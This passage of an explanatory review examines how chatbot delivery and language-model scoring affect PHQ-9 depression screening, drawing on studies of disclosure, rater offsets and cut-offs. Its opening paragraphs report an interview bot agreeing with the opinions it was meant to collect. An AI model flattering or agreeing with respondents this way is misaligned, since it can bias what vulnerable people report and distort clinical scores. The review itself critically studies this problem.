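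The bot also agreed with opinions it was supposed to collect. After one student described how companies might use AI to train staff, the bot agreed that this could speed up learning and improve accuracy, then asked about possible downsides. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between praising a person's effort, which can keep an interview going, and agreeing with what the person says. The bot did both, often in the same turn. In an interview about depression, a bot doing the same might thank someone for a detailed answer and then agree that their life sounds hopeless.

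The bot ran on a model from June 2025, and Zhang and colleagues treat their percentages as a snapshot of that version. Newer models still ask poor follow-up questions. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, with 450 people. In the interviews that participants rated worst, the most common failure was asking the same thing again and again. "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question," one person complained. Some interviewers did this much more than others despite using the same model, so the instructions and surrounding software clearly matter. A PHQ-9 chatbot that keeps asking until it gets a usable answer could frustrate people in the same way, and a tired user may pick any option to make it stop.

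Leading questions seem to be less common, at least in obvious forms. In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) used a language model to audit two AI interviewers' questions for wording that introduced new content, assumed something or judged an answer. The model rated only two questions from one system and three from the other in the worst category. But these were open-ended interviews without scored answers, and the audit judged only the questions, so it couldn't show whether a milder hint had changed anyone's answer. On the PHQ-9, a hint that moves someone from "several days" to "more than half the days" adds a point to their score.

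Giving the language model less to do can limit these problems. *MAGI* (2025) describes a system for psychiatric interviews in which one component follows the diagnostic protocol and another writes the questions. This should help keep the questions in order, but the wording can still vary. For the PHQ-9, ordinary code could display each item exactly as it appears on the form, and the model could choose from explanations that clinicians had written. The software could also record which explanations each person saw, so researchers could check whether the explanations changed the scores.

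A chatbot could also split the ambiguous question, as Conrad and Schober suggest for difficult survey questions. It could ask how often the baker wakes at night, then how often that has bothered them. The answers would be "nearly every day" and "not at all", and a clinician could see both. But people who fill in the form combine frequency and bother in their own ways, so neither answer reliably predicts what the baker would have ticked. Researchers would have to compare the new scores with diagnoses before applying a cut-off to them.

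## Whether people disclose more to a chatbot

A person who understands a PHQ-9 question still has to decide how much to admit. Someone who has felt like a failure nearly every day may answer "several days" because the true answer is embarrassing. Adjusting answers to make a better impression is called socially desirable responding. A chatbot could plausibly reduce or increase it.

People may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a doctor, because a chatbot can't think less of them. But a chatbot that greets people, expresses sympathy and refers back to what they said can increase social presence, the degree to which someone communicating through a device senses that another person is there. People may then try to make a good impression, as they do with an interviewer.

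People could disclose more to a chatbot than to a human interviewer, but less than they would on a form. The PHQ-9 is normally a form, so the comparison with a form matters more for its scores. However, several of the best-known experiments compared a machine with a human.

### When people think nobody is listening

Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, checked survey answers against university records. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone voice or a web survey, and asked them about flattering and unflattering parts of their time at university. People admitted more on the web than to the interviewer, and their web answers were more accurate. The results for the automated voice fell in between. Removing the human interviewer therefore seems to help, but a recorded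 voice may keep some of the feeling of talking to someone.

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, tested whether merely believing that a person is listening makes people guarded. They recruited 239 adults to talk to an animated woman on a screen. She asked a few introductory questions, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished on more positive subjects. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that software controlled her, and told the others that a colleague in the next room controlled her and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a hidden operator controlled some sessions and software controlled the rest.

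Afterwards, participants rated how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement. Those who believed the system was automatic averaged 16.5, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person was in control. They also scored lower on a questionnaire about impression management, averaging 56.3 compared with 59.8. Whether a person actually was in control made no significant difference to either measure. The published effect sizes are 0.75 standard deviations for fear and 0.37 for impression management, but the averages and test statistic for fear imply an effect of about 0.4.

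Both effects barely reached statistical significance. The analysis also left out more than a third of the people recruited, including everyone who answered incorrectly when asked who had controlled the system, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways. Neither measure shows what people disclosed. USC Today, the University of Southern California's news site, reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms" when they thought no human was observing, but to establish that, researchers would need to know the true symptoms, as Kreuter's team knew the true university records.

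The supposed operator was also an unseen observer, and one participant complained about strangers listening in. Patients may feel the same unease with a clinic's chatbot if they know that a doctor will read the conversation.

### The same questions on paper, on the web and in a chatbot

*Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* (Schick et al., 2022) compared a chatbot with paper and web forms. It analysed answers from 146 young adults in Germany, mostly students, with an average age of 24. Each person answered the same three questionnaires in all three formats, in counterbalanced order. Two of the questionnaires, the K10 and the BSI-18, measure psychological distress, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. The third, the AUDIT-3, has three questions about drinking.

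The chatbot followed fixed rules. It presented one item at a time, and people could answer by pressing a button or typing. To make it seem more like a person, the researchers gave it a human-like icon, a "typing" signal and a delay that depended on the length of its message. It could return a greeting or answer "How are you?" with a stock phrase, then repeat the questionnaire item.

| Average | Paper | Web form | Chatbot |
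|---|---|---|---|
| Distress in the past month (K10) | 19.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Distress in the past week (BSI-18) | 11.5 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| Alcohol use (AUDIT-3) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Social presence, from 1 to 7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Time in seconds | 185 | 129 | 265 |

People felt significantly more social presence with the chatbot, but their scores did not differ significantly between formats. Schick's team therefore reported no difference in socially desirable responding, which they had defined as a shift in these scores. People's general tendency to give flattering answers, measured with a separate questionnaire, did not predict a shift between formats either.

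Judging from the published correlations, the true difference in K10 scores between the chatbot and either form was probably less than one point for people like these participants. BSI-18 scores were about half a point lower with the chatbot. In a simple paired comparison, that difference would be slightly larger than chance usually produces. Even if it is real, it is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

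People in this study also filled in two ordinary forms, one on paper and one on the web, which gives a benchmark that the HopeBot study lacked. The published figures imply limits of agreement of roughly ±6 K10 points between paper and web, and ±6 to 7 points between chatbot and web. This chatbot therefore added little noise beyond what came from answering twice.

The chatbot took about twice as long as the web form, and people ranked it as more difficult and more complex than paper. They also ranked it as more burdensome than the web form, but slightly less burdensome than paper.

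Schick's team also varied what participants were told about who would see their answers. They told 72 people that nobody would review their responses immediately, and the other 74 that the research team would review them at once and might need to follow up. The researchers expected the chatbot to make people in the first group more guarded, because it might make them feel they had an audience, but they found no such effect. However, even the participants who expected an immediate review were identified only by a participant number, which is much less exposing than having a family doctor read your answers under your name.

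People had only about a minute between formats, so they could easily have remembered their answers and repeated them to be consistent. This matters most for the three drinking questions, which participants rated the most sensitive. Scores on these correlated at 0.99 across formats, as one would expect when people answer the same questions again within minutes. Schick's team also compared responses from only the first format each person used and again found no differences. But this comparison had about 49 people per format, so it could easily have missed a difference of two K10 points.

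The students were only moderately distressed and nothing depended on their answers, so most had little reason to hide anything. The experiment can't show what a severely depressed patient would admit, and it didn't test a chatbot that asks follow-up questions or responds with sympathy. The chatbot it used was rated 2.7 out of 7 for social presence, so it felt a little more like a person than a form does, but not much like one.

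### More human-like chatbots

*Application of humanization to survey chatbots*, by Rhim and colleagues (2022), compared a plain survey chatbot with one that introduced itself, used the respondent's name, varied its response speed and echoed answers. The sample was small, with 59 participants of middle-school age. With the more human-like chatbot, participants felt more social presence, spent longer answering, were more satisfied and disclosed more about themselves. They also gave more socially desirable answers, though Tirumala and colleagues describe this increase as slight.

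Those last two results can both be true, because how much people say is separate from how flattering it is. A teenager might write a long message about exams and a quarrel with a friend but leave out that they have been crying. A researcher counting personal details would record more disclosure, while a PHQ-9 score based on the same conversation might be too low.

Earlier experiments that Schick and colleagues cite fit this pattern. Chatbots with strong conversational skills or a human-like appearance drew more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions than ordinary formats, while simpler chatbots did not. Modern language models converse much better than the chatbot Schick and colleagues used, so the study's reassuring result may not apply to them.

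*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, a meta-analysis of 142 papers on text-based chatbots, found that human-like features had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations on people's responses (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.44). That average combines outcomes such as trust, rapport and attitudes, so we can't use it to estimate how much a name or a typing indicator would change a depression score.

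More social presence doesn't always make people more guarded, either. In an experiment connected with the European Social Survey, Jäckle and colleagues found that people gave far more socially desirable answers by telephone than face to face, although an interviewer in the room surely has more social presence. This is possibly because people find it easier to trust someone they can see. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports another result that conflicts with the virtual-interviewer experiment. People who fear judgement may prefer a machine, but those who want sympathy may open up more to a listener who seems able to feel it.

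Zhou, in *The influence of communicating agent on users' willingness to interact*, found that the choice between a chatbot and a human agent mattered most for people who are especially conscious of how others see them, and when the information was sensitive. An average across all participants can hide such differences, and a sample of less self-conscious students answering mild questions would be a poor test of the effect.

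### What people say about AI interviewers

Recent studies of language-model interviewers have mostly measured how comfortable respondents feel. In the telephone surveys by Leybzon and colleagues, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human discussing subjects such as personal finances, crime and violence. Six people in the second survey said they were more comfortable with the AI, compared with none in the first. Comfort may encourage honesty, but respondents were comparing the AI with a hypothetical human interviewer, and people who dislike talking to software are less likely to finish such a survey.

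Five of the 15 students whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed with a voice bot said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. A researcher was on the video call throughout, so the lack of a visible reaction was apparently what mattered to these students. One, who spoke English as a second language, liked that the bot never seemed confused.

The same lack of pressure made some students put in less effort. One said they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into their answers. The bot did little to counter this, since only 4.9% of its turns asked for an example or more detail. Sincere but shallow answers could be as much of a problem for a PHQ-9 chatbot as dishonest ones.

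The clinical evidence is more limited. In *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health*, Mlakar, Šafran and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 106 psychiatric patients aged 10 to 19 to a psychiatrist, a rule-based chatbot on a tablet or a humanoid robot. All three asked the same ten open questions on topics such as mood, worries and coping, and patients answered aloud. On a five-point scale, patients rated communication at 3.9 with the psychiatrist, 3.0 with the chatbot and 3.2 with the robot. Willingness to repeat the interview did not differ significantly between the groups.

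The trial did not directly measure whether patients disclosed more in one format. The researchers gave them a questionnaire on socially desirable responding, but used it to predict satisfaction. Experts who watched the recordings rated the interviews as similarly useful on most points, which suggests that patients did not say much less to the chatbot. But the experts could see which format they were watching, and patients may still leave out their most embarrassing symptom in a useful interview.

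The HopeBot study is the closest test of whether people disclose more to a language model on the PHQ-9. Guo and colleagues found almost no average difference between the scores from HopeBot and those from the form, so people don't seem to have admitted many more symptoms to HopeBot. But anyone who had just hidden a symptom on the form would have had to contradict themselves to admit it to HopeBot.

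### Speaking and typing

Many chatbots, including HopeBot, let people choose between speech and text, and the choice affects how much they say. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a voice interview, a text chat or a choice between the two, all about migration policy. In the interviews that could be analysed, people who spoke used an average of 609 words, compared with 300 for people who typed.

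But voice also put people off. Dropout was concentrated among those who had to use it, and most people who had a choice picked text. Only 56% of voice users reported no difficulty answering, compared with 79% of text users. People who completed a voice interview were therefore probably more comfortable speaking to software than the average participant. The two versions also ran on different models, so speech alone doesn't explain the gap in words.

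More words don't necessarily mean more disclosure. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, rated how much personal information and how many thoughts and feelings users' messages revealed, and found that text users disclosed more than voice users. Speaking is quick, so people may add words without adding anything private. Typing also lets them reconsider a sentence before sending it, and nobody nearby can overhear.

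Within the voice group, people disclosed more overall to an engaging voice than to a neutral one, particularly information and thoughts. But people who talked to the neutral voice used emotional words at least as often. A warm voice may therefore lead people to talk more about themselves without describing their feelings more, and on the PHQ-9 feelings matter more than most biographical detail.

Tirumala and colleagues note that AI interviewers have usually converted speech to text before the language model processes it. This discards information carried by the voice. If someone says "I'm fine" while crying, a human interviewer would probably ask again, but the model receives the same two words as it would from a cheerful person.

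In the migration interviews, typed answers kept getting shorter after about the tenth exchange, much more so than spoken ones, and many text users said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time. HopeBot gave the PHQ-9 after a long opening chat, so someone tired of typing by then may answer "not really" to finish sooner. This would lower their score even if they weren't trying to look good.

Kim and Gweon (2019) compared a web survey with a chatbot survey, each in a formal and a casual style. People gave fewer careless, easy answers to the chatbot, and fewer still when its style was casual. The casual style didn't reduce such answers in the web survey. A chat may hold people's attention better than a form until the chat gets long enough to tire them.

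### Privacy, politeness and depression

People can feel unjudged by a chatbot and still risk their privacy. A paper PHQ-9 contains nine ticks, but a conversation may include the name of an employer, a recent divorce and a dispute with a neighbour. *Disclose with Care* (2026) warns that people may tell interview chatbots more than the questions require, and that language models with web search make it easier to identify someone from such details. People who know this may hold back. One of Zhang's students disliked the idea of a system monitoring everything that passed through it, even though the interview was only about AI tools.

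People may also want to please a warm interviewer, which could raise or lower their PHQ-9 score. Someone the chatbot has praised for coping well may not want to mention a bad week. Someone else may feel that a depression chatbot expects symptoms, and mention a minor one to avoid disappointing it. These effects may grow with repeated use. Gratch and colleagues cite work in which socially desirable responding increased as patients kept talking to a virtual human, but decreased with a text-based system. If the wish to please does grow, a clinic that gives the PHQ-9 every month could mistake its effect on the scores for recovery.

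Most of this evidence comes from topics other than depression, including university records, crime, money and migration policy. Only the HopeBot study compared PHQ-9 totals. Schick's questionnaires covered depression as part of general distress, and only 15 of Mlakar's patients had a diagnosed depressive episode. The virtual-interviewer experiment included questions about psychological symptoms, but it measured fear and impression management rather than symptom scores.

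Findings about other sensitive subjects may not carry over, because the PHQ-9 mixes embarrassing symptoms with ordinary ones. Few people mind admitting that they sleep badly, but many would rather not say they feel like a failure, and suicidal thoughts are even harder to mention. If a chatbot makes people more honest, scores should rise more on worthlessness than on sleep. If it only sorts vague replies into higher answer options, both scores would probably rise. A study that randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a form and published the scores for each item could help distinguish these explanations.

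## Turning a conversation into questionnaire scores

In an open conversation with a chatbot, a scoring model turns the person's words into numbers instead of the person choosing them, so the result is partly the model's rating.

Suppose someone telling a chatbot about their divorce mentions lying awake most nights and not bothering to cook, but never mentions concentration. The scoring model has to classify "most nights" as "more than half the days" or "nearly every day", and not cooking as a sign of poor appetite, tiredness or lost interest. It must also either score concentration as 0 or estimate it from how depressed the person seems. Two careful readers could easily give scores several points apart. Chatbots such as HopeBot avoid most of these problems by asking every item.

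The resulting scores agree with self-reports about as well as another person's ratings do. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* found an average correlation of 0.42 between language models' ratings of short spoken diaries and the speakers' own reports. Self-reports typically correlate at 0.43 to 0.45 with ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians.

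### How Lin built 880 raters

Lin's study is the most thorough test of how much such ratings depend on the rater. It used recordings of adults talking about their lives and problems with an animated interviewer, which an operator controlled from another room. Of the 189 participants, 57 had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 before the interview.

All 11 models were open models that anyone can download, with about 1 to 21 billion parameters. Each model read either the participant's words alone or the whole dialogue. The five versions of the instructions differed in substance as well as style. One required the model to score any symptom that had not come up as "not at all", while another required it to use every cue, including tone and what the participant avoided. For each symptom, the model answered with a digit from 0 to 3, with a letter from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day",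 or with the letters reversed, so that A meant "nearly every day".

Lin's software read the probability that a model gave to each option, instead of having the model write out an answer, and turned these probabilities into a score in one of two ways. Suppose a model gives 10% to "not at all", 40% to "several days", 30% to "more than half the days" and 20% to "nearly every day". The most likely option gives a score of 1, but the probability-weighted average is 1.6. If all eight symptoms had these probabilities, the total would be 8 by the first method and 12.8 by the second, which are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

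Lin also asked each model directly for a total. Each model, with each view of the transcript, rated the symptoms in 30 ways (five instructions, three answer formats and two scoring methods) and the total in 10 ways. With eleven models and two views, this gives 880 raters.

No participant got the same screening result from all the raters. One participant had a PHQ-8 total of 5, well below the cut-off, but half of the raters flagged that person as positive.

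### Why two equally accurate raters can flag different numbers of people

Researchers often judge a scoring model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who screened positive on the form than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that scores everyone who screened positive above everyone who did not.

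For example, a model might give scores of 12 and 16 to two people who screened positive, and 5, 9 and 13 to three who did not. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. If the model scored everyone six points higher, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but a cut-off of 10 would flag all five people instead of three.

Lin found this problem in real ratings. The table compares typical versions of two models, with results scaled to 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the form.

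| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Flagged, and positive on the form | 16 | 29 |
| Flagged, but negative on the form | 8 | 51 |
| Missed, though positive on the form | 14 | 1 |

The two models have practically equal AUCs, but in a clinic one would miss almost half of the people who screened positive on the form, and the other would send most healthy people for further assessment. The difference comes from each rater's offset, the average amount by which it scores people above or below their own PHQ-8 totals. Near the middle of the range, raters flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of offset.

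Across all 880 raters, the AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.88. Lin looked separately at the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, a level that published evaluations often treat as acceptable. Two of these raters, picked at random, disagreed 40% of the time about whether to flag a person, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

That figure depends on which raters count as reasonable. Lin's grid included some odd choices, such as telling the model to answer as if it were the participant. Among 44 raters with conventional instructions, digit answers and averaged probabilities, disagreement was 31%. It was 12% among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but a clinic can only identify such raters if it already has questionnaire scores to check them against.

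### How much of a score comes from the model

Lin also divided the variation in scores by source. In a table with a row for each participant and a column for each rater, scores that mainly reflected the participants would differ between rows but be similar within each row.

Scores varied more with the choice of model than with the participant. Among the 330 raters that averaged the probabilities and added up the eight symptoms, the choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% arose because the answer format affected some models more than others, and 8.1% because models scored participants differently relative to one another. Even counting every component that involves participants, they account for only 31% of the variance.

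These percentages would change with a different set of models, and very small models probably increase the share of variance explained by the choice of model. But when Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the choice of model still explained 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as the participants did. The pattern also held in 86 new interviews with a fully automatic interviewer, where participants explained 13.0% of the variance and the choice of model explained 26.2%.

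Some choices that have nothing to do with depression changed the scores. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. A model that tends to pick A regardless of its meaning would produce this effect. The effect also matters when models answer questionnaires about themselves. Labeling the answers with digits instead avoids the problem and gave more accurate rankings. Running one model in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its screening decisions, so a developer could change people's results through seemingly routine maintenance.

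The share flagged fell by a median of 27 percentage points when the instructions said to count only symptoms that participants explicitly reported. This instruction changes the scoring rule because it determines how to treat a symptom that never came up.

The raters also responded to things other than depression. People who talked more got flagged more often than others with the same PHQ-8 score. If the talking itself caused this, a chatbot that draws out longer answers could raise scores without anyone being more depressed or more honest. The ratings also tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress as closely as they tracked the PHQ-8. Depression and post-traumatic stress overlapped so much among these participants that Lin couldn't tell whether the models were confusing the two.

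### What recalibration repairs

If the main problem is that raters score consistently too high or too low, adjusting their cut-offs should help. Lin tested this by treating 40 randomly chosen participants as local patients with known PHQ-8 scores. For each rater that ranked these 40 well enough, Lin chose the cut-off that flagged the same number of them as had screened positive on the form. Lin then applied the new cut-offs to everyone else and repeated the process with 200 random selections.

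Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. This is a large improvement for 40 questionnaires, but only 30% of participants had screened positive, so flagging nobody would have been about 70% accurate.

The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because moving a cut-off changes how many people a rater flags, but not how it ranks them. When Lin made the better raters each flag the same number of people, two of them still disagreed on 18% of participants, and about 30% of the people on one rater's list were missing from the other's.

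Raters can also agree more by making the same mistakes. Recalibration with linear regression reduced disagreement to 16%, but the typical rater then found only 42% of the people who had screened positive. Choosing cut-offs that kept at least 80% of the positive cases among the 40 raised that share to 78%, but disagreement was then 27%.

Corrections don't always carry over to a new setting. Lin took each rater's average offset from the original interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores in the 86 new interviews. The median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, well below the 34% who had screened positive. Reusing the adjusted cut-offs worked better and flagged 37%. Lin added the recalibration analyses after seeing the main results, so they are more tentative than the planned comparisons.

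A clinic that only wants to know how common depression is among its patients may not need the scoring model. The 40 questionnaires alone gave an estimate with a 95% interval 27 percentage points wide, and adding the model's ratings narrowed it only to 25 points.

The study was also a hard test for the models. The interviewer did not go through the PHQ-8 items one by one, so models often had to rate symptoms with little or no evidence. The licence for the recordings required Lin to process them locally, which ruled out the leading commercial models. The models tested could not reason before answering. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so the study doesn't show whether people would have agreed any better.

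### Stronger models and human raters

In Lin's study, larger models ranked people better, but the share of people they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points depending on the other choices. Nobody seems to have repeated the test of the full grid of choices with frontier models. Several studies from 2026 have tested parts of the question, mostly with scales that clinicians complete after an interview.

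*ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the transcripts of 204 clinical interviews and compared their scores with human ratings. Each symptom had its own prompt, which told the model to find the relevant passages, justify a rating and then give a number. The table shows results for the Hamilton depression scale, without two items that require seeing the patient. The last column, calculated from the published errors and intraclass correlations, gives the size of the offset but not its direction.

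| Model | Correlation with human ratings | Average absolute error | Implied average offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS | 0.81 | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.80 | 3.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.84 | 3.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.84 | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |

The model whose scores correlated best with the human ratings had the second-largest offset. On the Hamilton anxiety scale, Llama 4 Scout's scores were off by more than 16 points on average, but their correlation with the human ratings was 0.62. Better models can therefore still have an offset, but the differences between most of these models were much smaller than those Lin found.

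More detailed instructions did not reliably fix the offsets. When Vail's team added experts' rules for difficult cases, the average error on the depression scale fell from 3.2 to 2.7 points for GPT OSS but rose from 3.3 to 3.8 for Gemini. One rule was to ignore insomnia with an obvious outside cause. Without these rules, all five models rated insomnia too high. *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic* found that ChatGPT-4o also rated insomnia too high when scoring ten interviews with people acting as patients, even though its total scores agreed almost perfectly with the experts'.

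The models seem to differ less when the interview is structured. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from drug trials in which clinicians followed a script for each of ten depression symptoms. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had average errors of 4.04, 4.08 and 4.13 points on a 60-point scale, and their correlations with expert ratings were all about 0.85. This is encouraging for chatbots that ask about every item. But similar average errors don't prove that the models agreed about individual patients, and the comparison used only one prompting method.

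A much smaller model, which Fodor's team trained on 1,100 rated interviews, did better than all three, with an average error of 2.96 points. Its advantage over GPT-4.1 was greatest on the item about suicidal thoughts. The team suspects that GPT-4.1's safety training made its ratings of that item more cautious. Vail's and Fodor's teams both worked for companies that develop such systems.

The instructions still matter for newer models. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, had GPT-5.6 Terra read transcripts of chatbot interviews with 101 volunteers in Iran. With a simple prompt, it proposed a diagnosis for 74 people. When it also had to look up diagnostic criteria and set out the evidence for and against each possibility, it proposed one for 61. Two psychologists who read the same transcripts settled on a diagnosis for 43. The model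 included all 43 of these people with the simple prompt and 42 of them with the longer one, so almost all the disagreement was about whom else to include. Similarly, Lin's more lenient raters flagged almost everyone the strict ones did, and others too.

Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026), 108 clinicians, most early in their careers, watched videos of up to three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Two clinicians who had seen the same video gave the same rating 65.4% of the time. The clinicians' average accuracy was 68% when measured against an expert panel. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 72% from the transcripts alone, but the weakest of the ten models reached 49%.

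The clinicians' 35% disagreement isn't directly comparable with Lin's 40%, because the clinicians chose among three options for each symptom, while Lin's raters made one yes-or-no decision per person. But the study shows that we shouldn't judge a scoring model as if human raters agreed perfectly.

### Interviews designed to produce a score

Some systems both conduct the interview and score it. In Aiberry, an early example, an animated character called Botberry asks people to talk about themselves. UT Austin's *AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression* describes how the app analysed people's words along with audio and video cues, then produced a score for depression risk.

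Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales*, tested the app with 393 adults. The app's scores correlated at 0.73 with those from a depression form, and the average error was 3.3 points. When the two scores differed substantially, clinicians chose between them without knowing which was which. According to the study, 90% of the app's scores agreed with either the form or the clinicians. This measure is generous because it gave the app two chances to be right. The form's scores would need to be judged the same way to support the claim that the app equalled the form.

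*Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* gave the Beck questionnaire through ChatGPT and stayed closer to a fixed set of questions. A custom version of GPT-4o asked ten questions in a set order and did not comment on the answers. For self-blame, for instance, it asked whether people were more self-critical than before, whether they blamed themselves for their shortcomings and whether they worried that bad events were their fault. It then matched the combined answers to one of four statements, from "I do not blame myself" (0) to "I blame myself for anything bad that happens" (3).

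The conversation identified clinical diagnoses better than the PHQ-9 form did, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.86. At a cut-off of 3, it flagged 25 of the 28 people with depression and 10 of the 87 without it. But the researchers chose that cut-off because it worked best in this sample, which makes the result look better than it would in new patients. At the questionnaire's usual cut-off of 4, the conversation still flagged 22 of the people with depression and only 2 of those without it.

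The PHQ-9 did unusually badly in this study, partly because the researchers did not invite people with severe depression, for safety. The people with depression had a median score of 6, and even a cut-off of 9 would have identified only 7 of the 28. The paper reports that the PHQ-9 agreed with the diagnosis for 71.4% of participants, but that figure is its sensitivity. Its published sensitivity and specificity imply agreement of about 83%, much closer to the conversation's 88.7%.

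The conversation's advantage may also come from Beck's questions rather than from ChatGPT. The researchers gave a separate group of 67 students the Beck questionnaire in both formats, but used this group to compare satisfaction. The students were slightly more satisfied with the conversation, rating it 20.3 on average, compared with 19.5 for the form.

### Scores from everyday chats

Scoring everyday chats could help a service monitor people who have stopped filling in questionnaires, but the model has to rely on whatever they happen to mention.

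Tieleman and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, to predict PHQ-9 totals from users' first week of messages with the Ash chatbot. They had PHQ-9 scores for 3,953 users and held out 422 of them for testing. In that group, the predicted totals correlated with the form at 0.67, and the AUC at the usual cut-off was 0.88. The average error was 3.98 points, compared with about 5 points for guessing the average score for everyone. The conversations therefore contain useful information, but not enough for a precise individual score.

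The model rated people with few symptoms too high and people with many symptoms too low, so adding the same number to every score wouldn't correct the errors. It placed only one of the 29 users with minimal depression on the form in the minimal band, and only 51 of the 127 users with severe depression in the severe band. Models trained to minimise their average error tend to do this, because guessing near the middle keeps that error lower when the evidence is weak. Stretching the scores would correct the average at each end but enlarge the random errors.

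About 82% of the users had scored 10 or more, so the training data included few people with mild or no symptoms. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores for users who had not completed the form, and added 521 whose estimated scores were below 10. They later added 1,892 more users scored by their own model. The final model was thus trained partly on other models' ratings, although the team tested it only against real PHQ-9 scores. It still flagged more than a third of the test users who had scored below 10.

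Some of the apparent errors may come from the form. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for contradictions between the forms and the conversations of 750 users, and found direct evidence against the overall PHQ-9 score in 10.1% of all cases and 33.3% of those with minimal scores. Some people may have rushed through the form, but the conversations took place in the following week, so others may have felt worse by then. Claude is also another language model and may have its own offset. All the authors work for and own shares in Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

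Ordinary ChatGPT conversations were much less informative. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8. People who screened positive, with a score of 10 or more, had more conversations about mental health (5.7% compared with 3.1%) and used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% compared with 9.7%). But the best prediction from participants' language had an AUC of only 0.591. It flagged about half of the people who had screened positive. Only 34% of the people it flagged had screened positive, compared with 25% of the whole group, so a flag gave a clinician very little information. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that the method was too weak for screening.

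The gap between 0.88 and 0.59 has several likely causes. People come to Ash to talk about how they feel, while most ChatGPT conversations are about other things. The ChatGPT histories could go back many months, but the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks. Sehgal's team also used simple statistical models based mainly on the kinds of words people used, so a trained language model might do better with the same conversations.

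In both studies, it is also unclear whose words the score reflects. Ash's scoring model read the chatbot's messages as well as the user's, and in Sehgal's data ChatGPT's replies differed slightly between people with high and low PHQ-8 scores. In Lin's study, the interviewer's side of the conversation alone gave a median AUC of 0.59, probably because follow-up questions reflect what the person has just said. If a scoring model reads both sides, its scores may therefore depend partly on how the chatbot reacts to the person. Making the chatbot more sympathetic could change the scores even if users' messages stayed the same.

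## Using chatbot scores for screening and follow-up

A two-point difference between a chatbot and a form won't change how a doctor responds to a score of 22, but near the cut-off it can determine whether someone gets a follow-up appointment. It can also make a patient appear to be recovering.

### Screening near the cut-off

The table uses invented form totals for 100 patients to show how many would screen positive if a chatbot scored everyone two points higher or lower.

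| Form total | Patients | Positive on the form | Positive if the chatbot adds 2 | Positive if the chatbot subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 or more | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 38 | 14 |

Adding two points produces 14 more positive results, so the clinic has to carry out over 50% more assessments. Few of the extra patients are likely to have major depression, since only 5 of the 41 people with major depression in Kroenke's study scored below 10. Subtracting two points is probably the worse error, because ten people no longer screen positive and any who are depressed may not get an assessment.

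Moving the cut-off to 12 or 8 would correct for these constant shifts, but not for errors that go in both directions. Suppose the chatbot scores half the patients at each total two points too high and the other half two points too low. Seven people would then change from negative to positive, and five from positive to negative. The number of positives would rise only from 24 to 26, but 12 people would get the wrong result.

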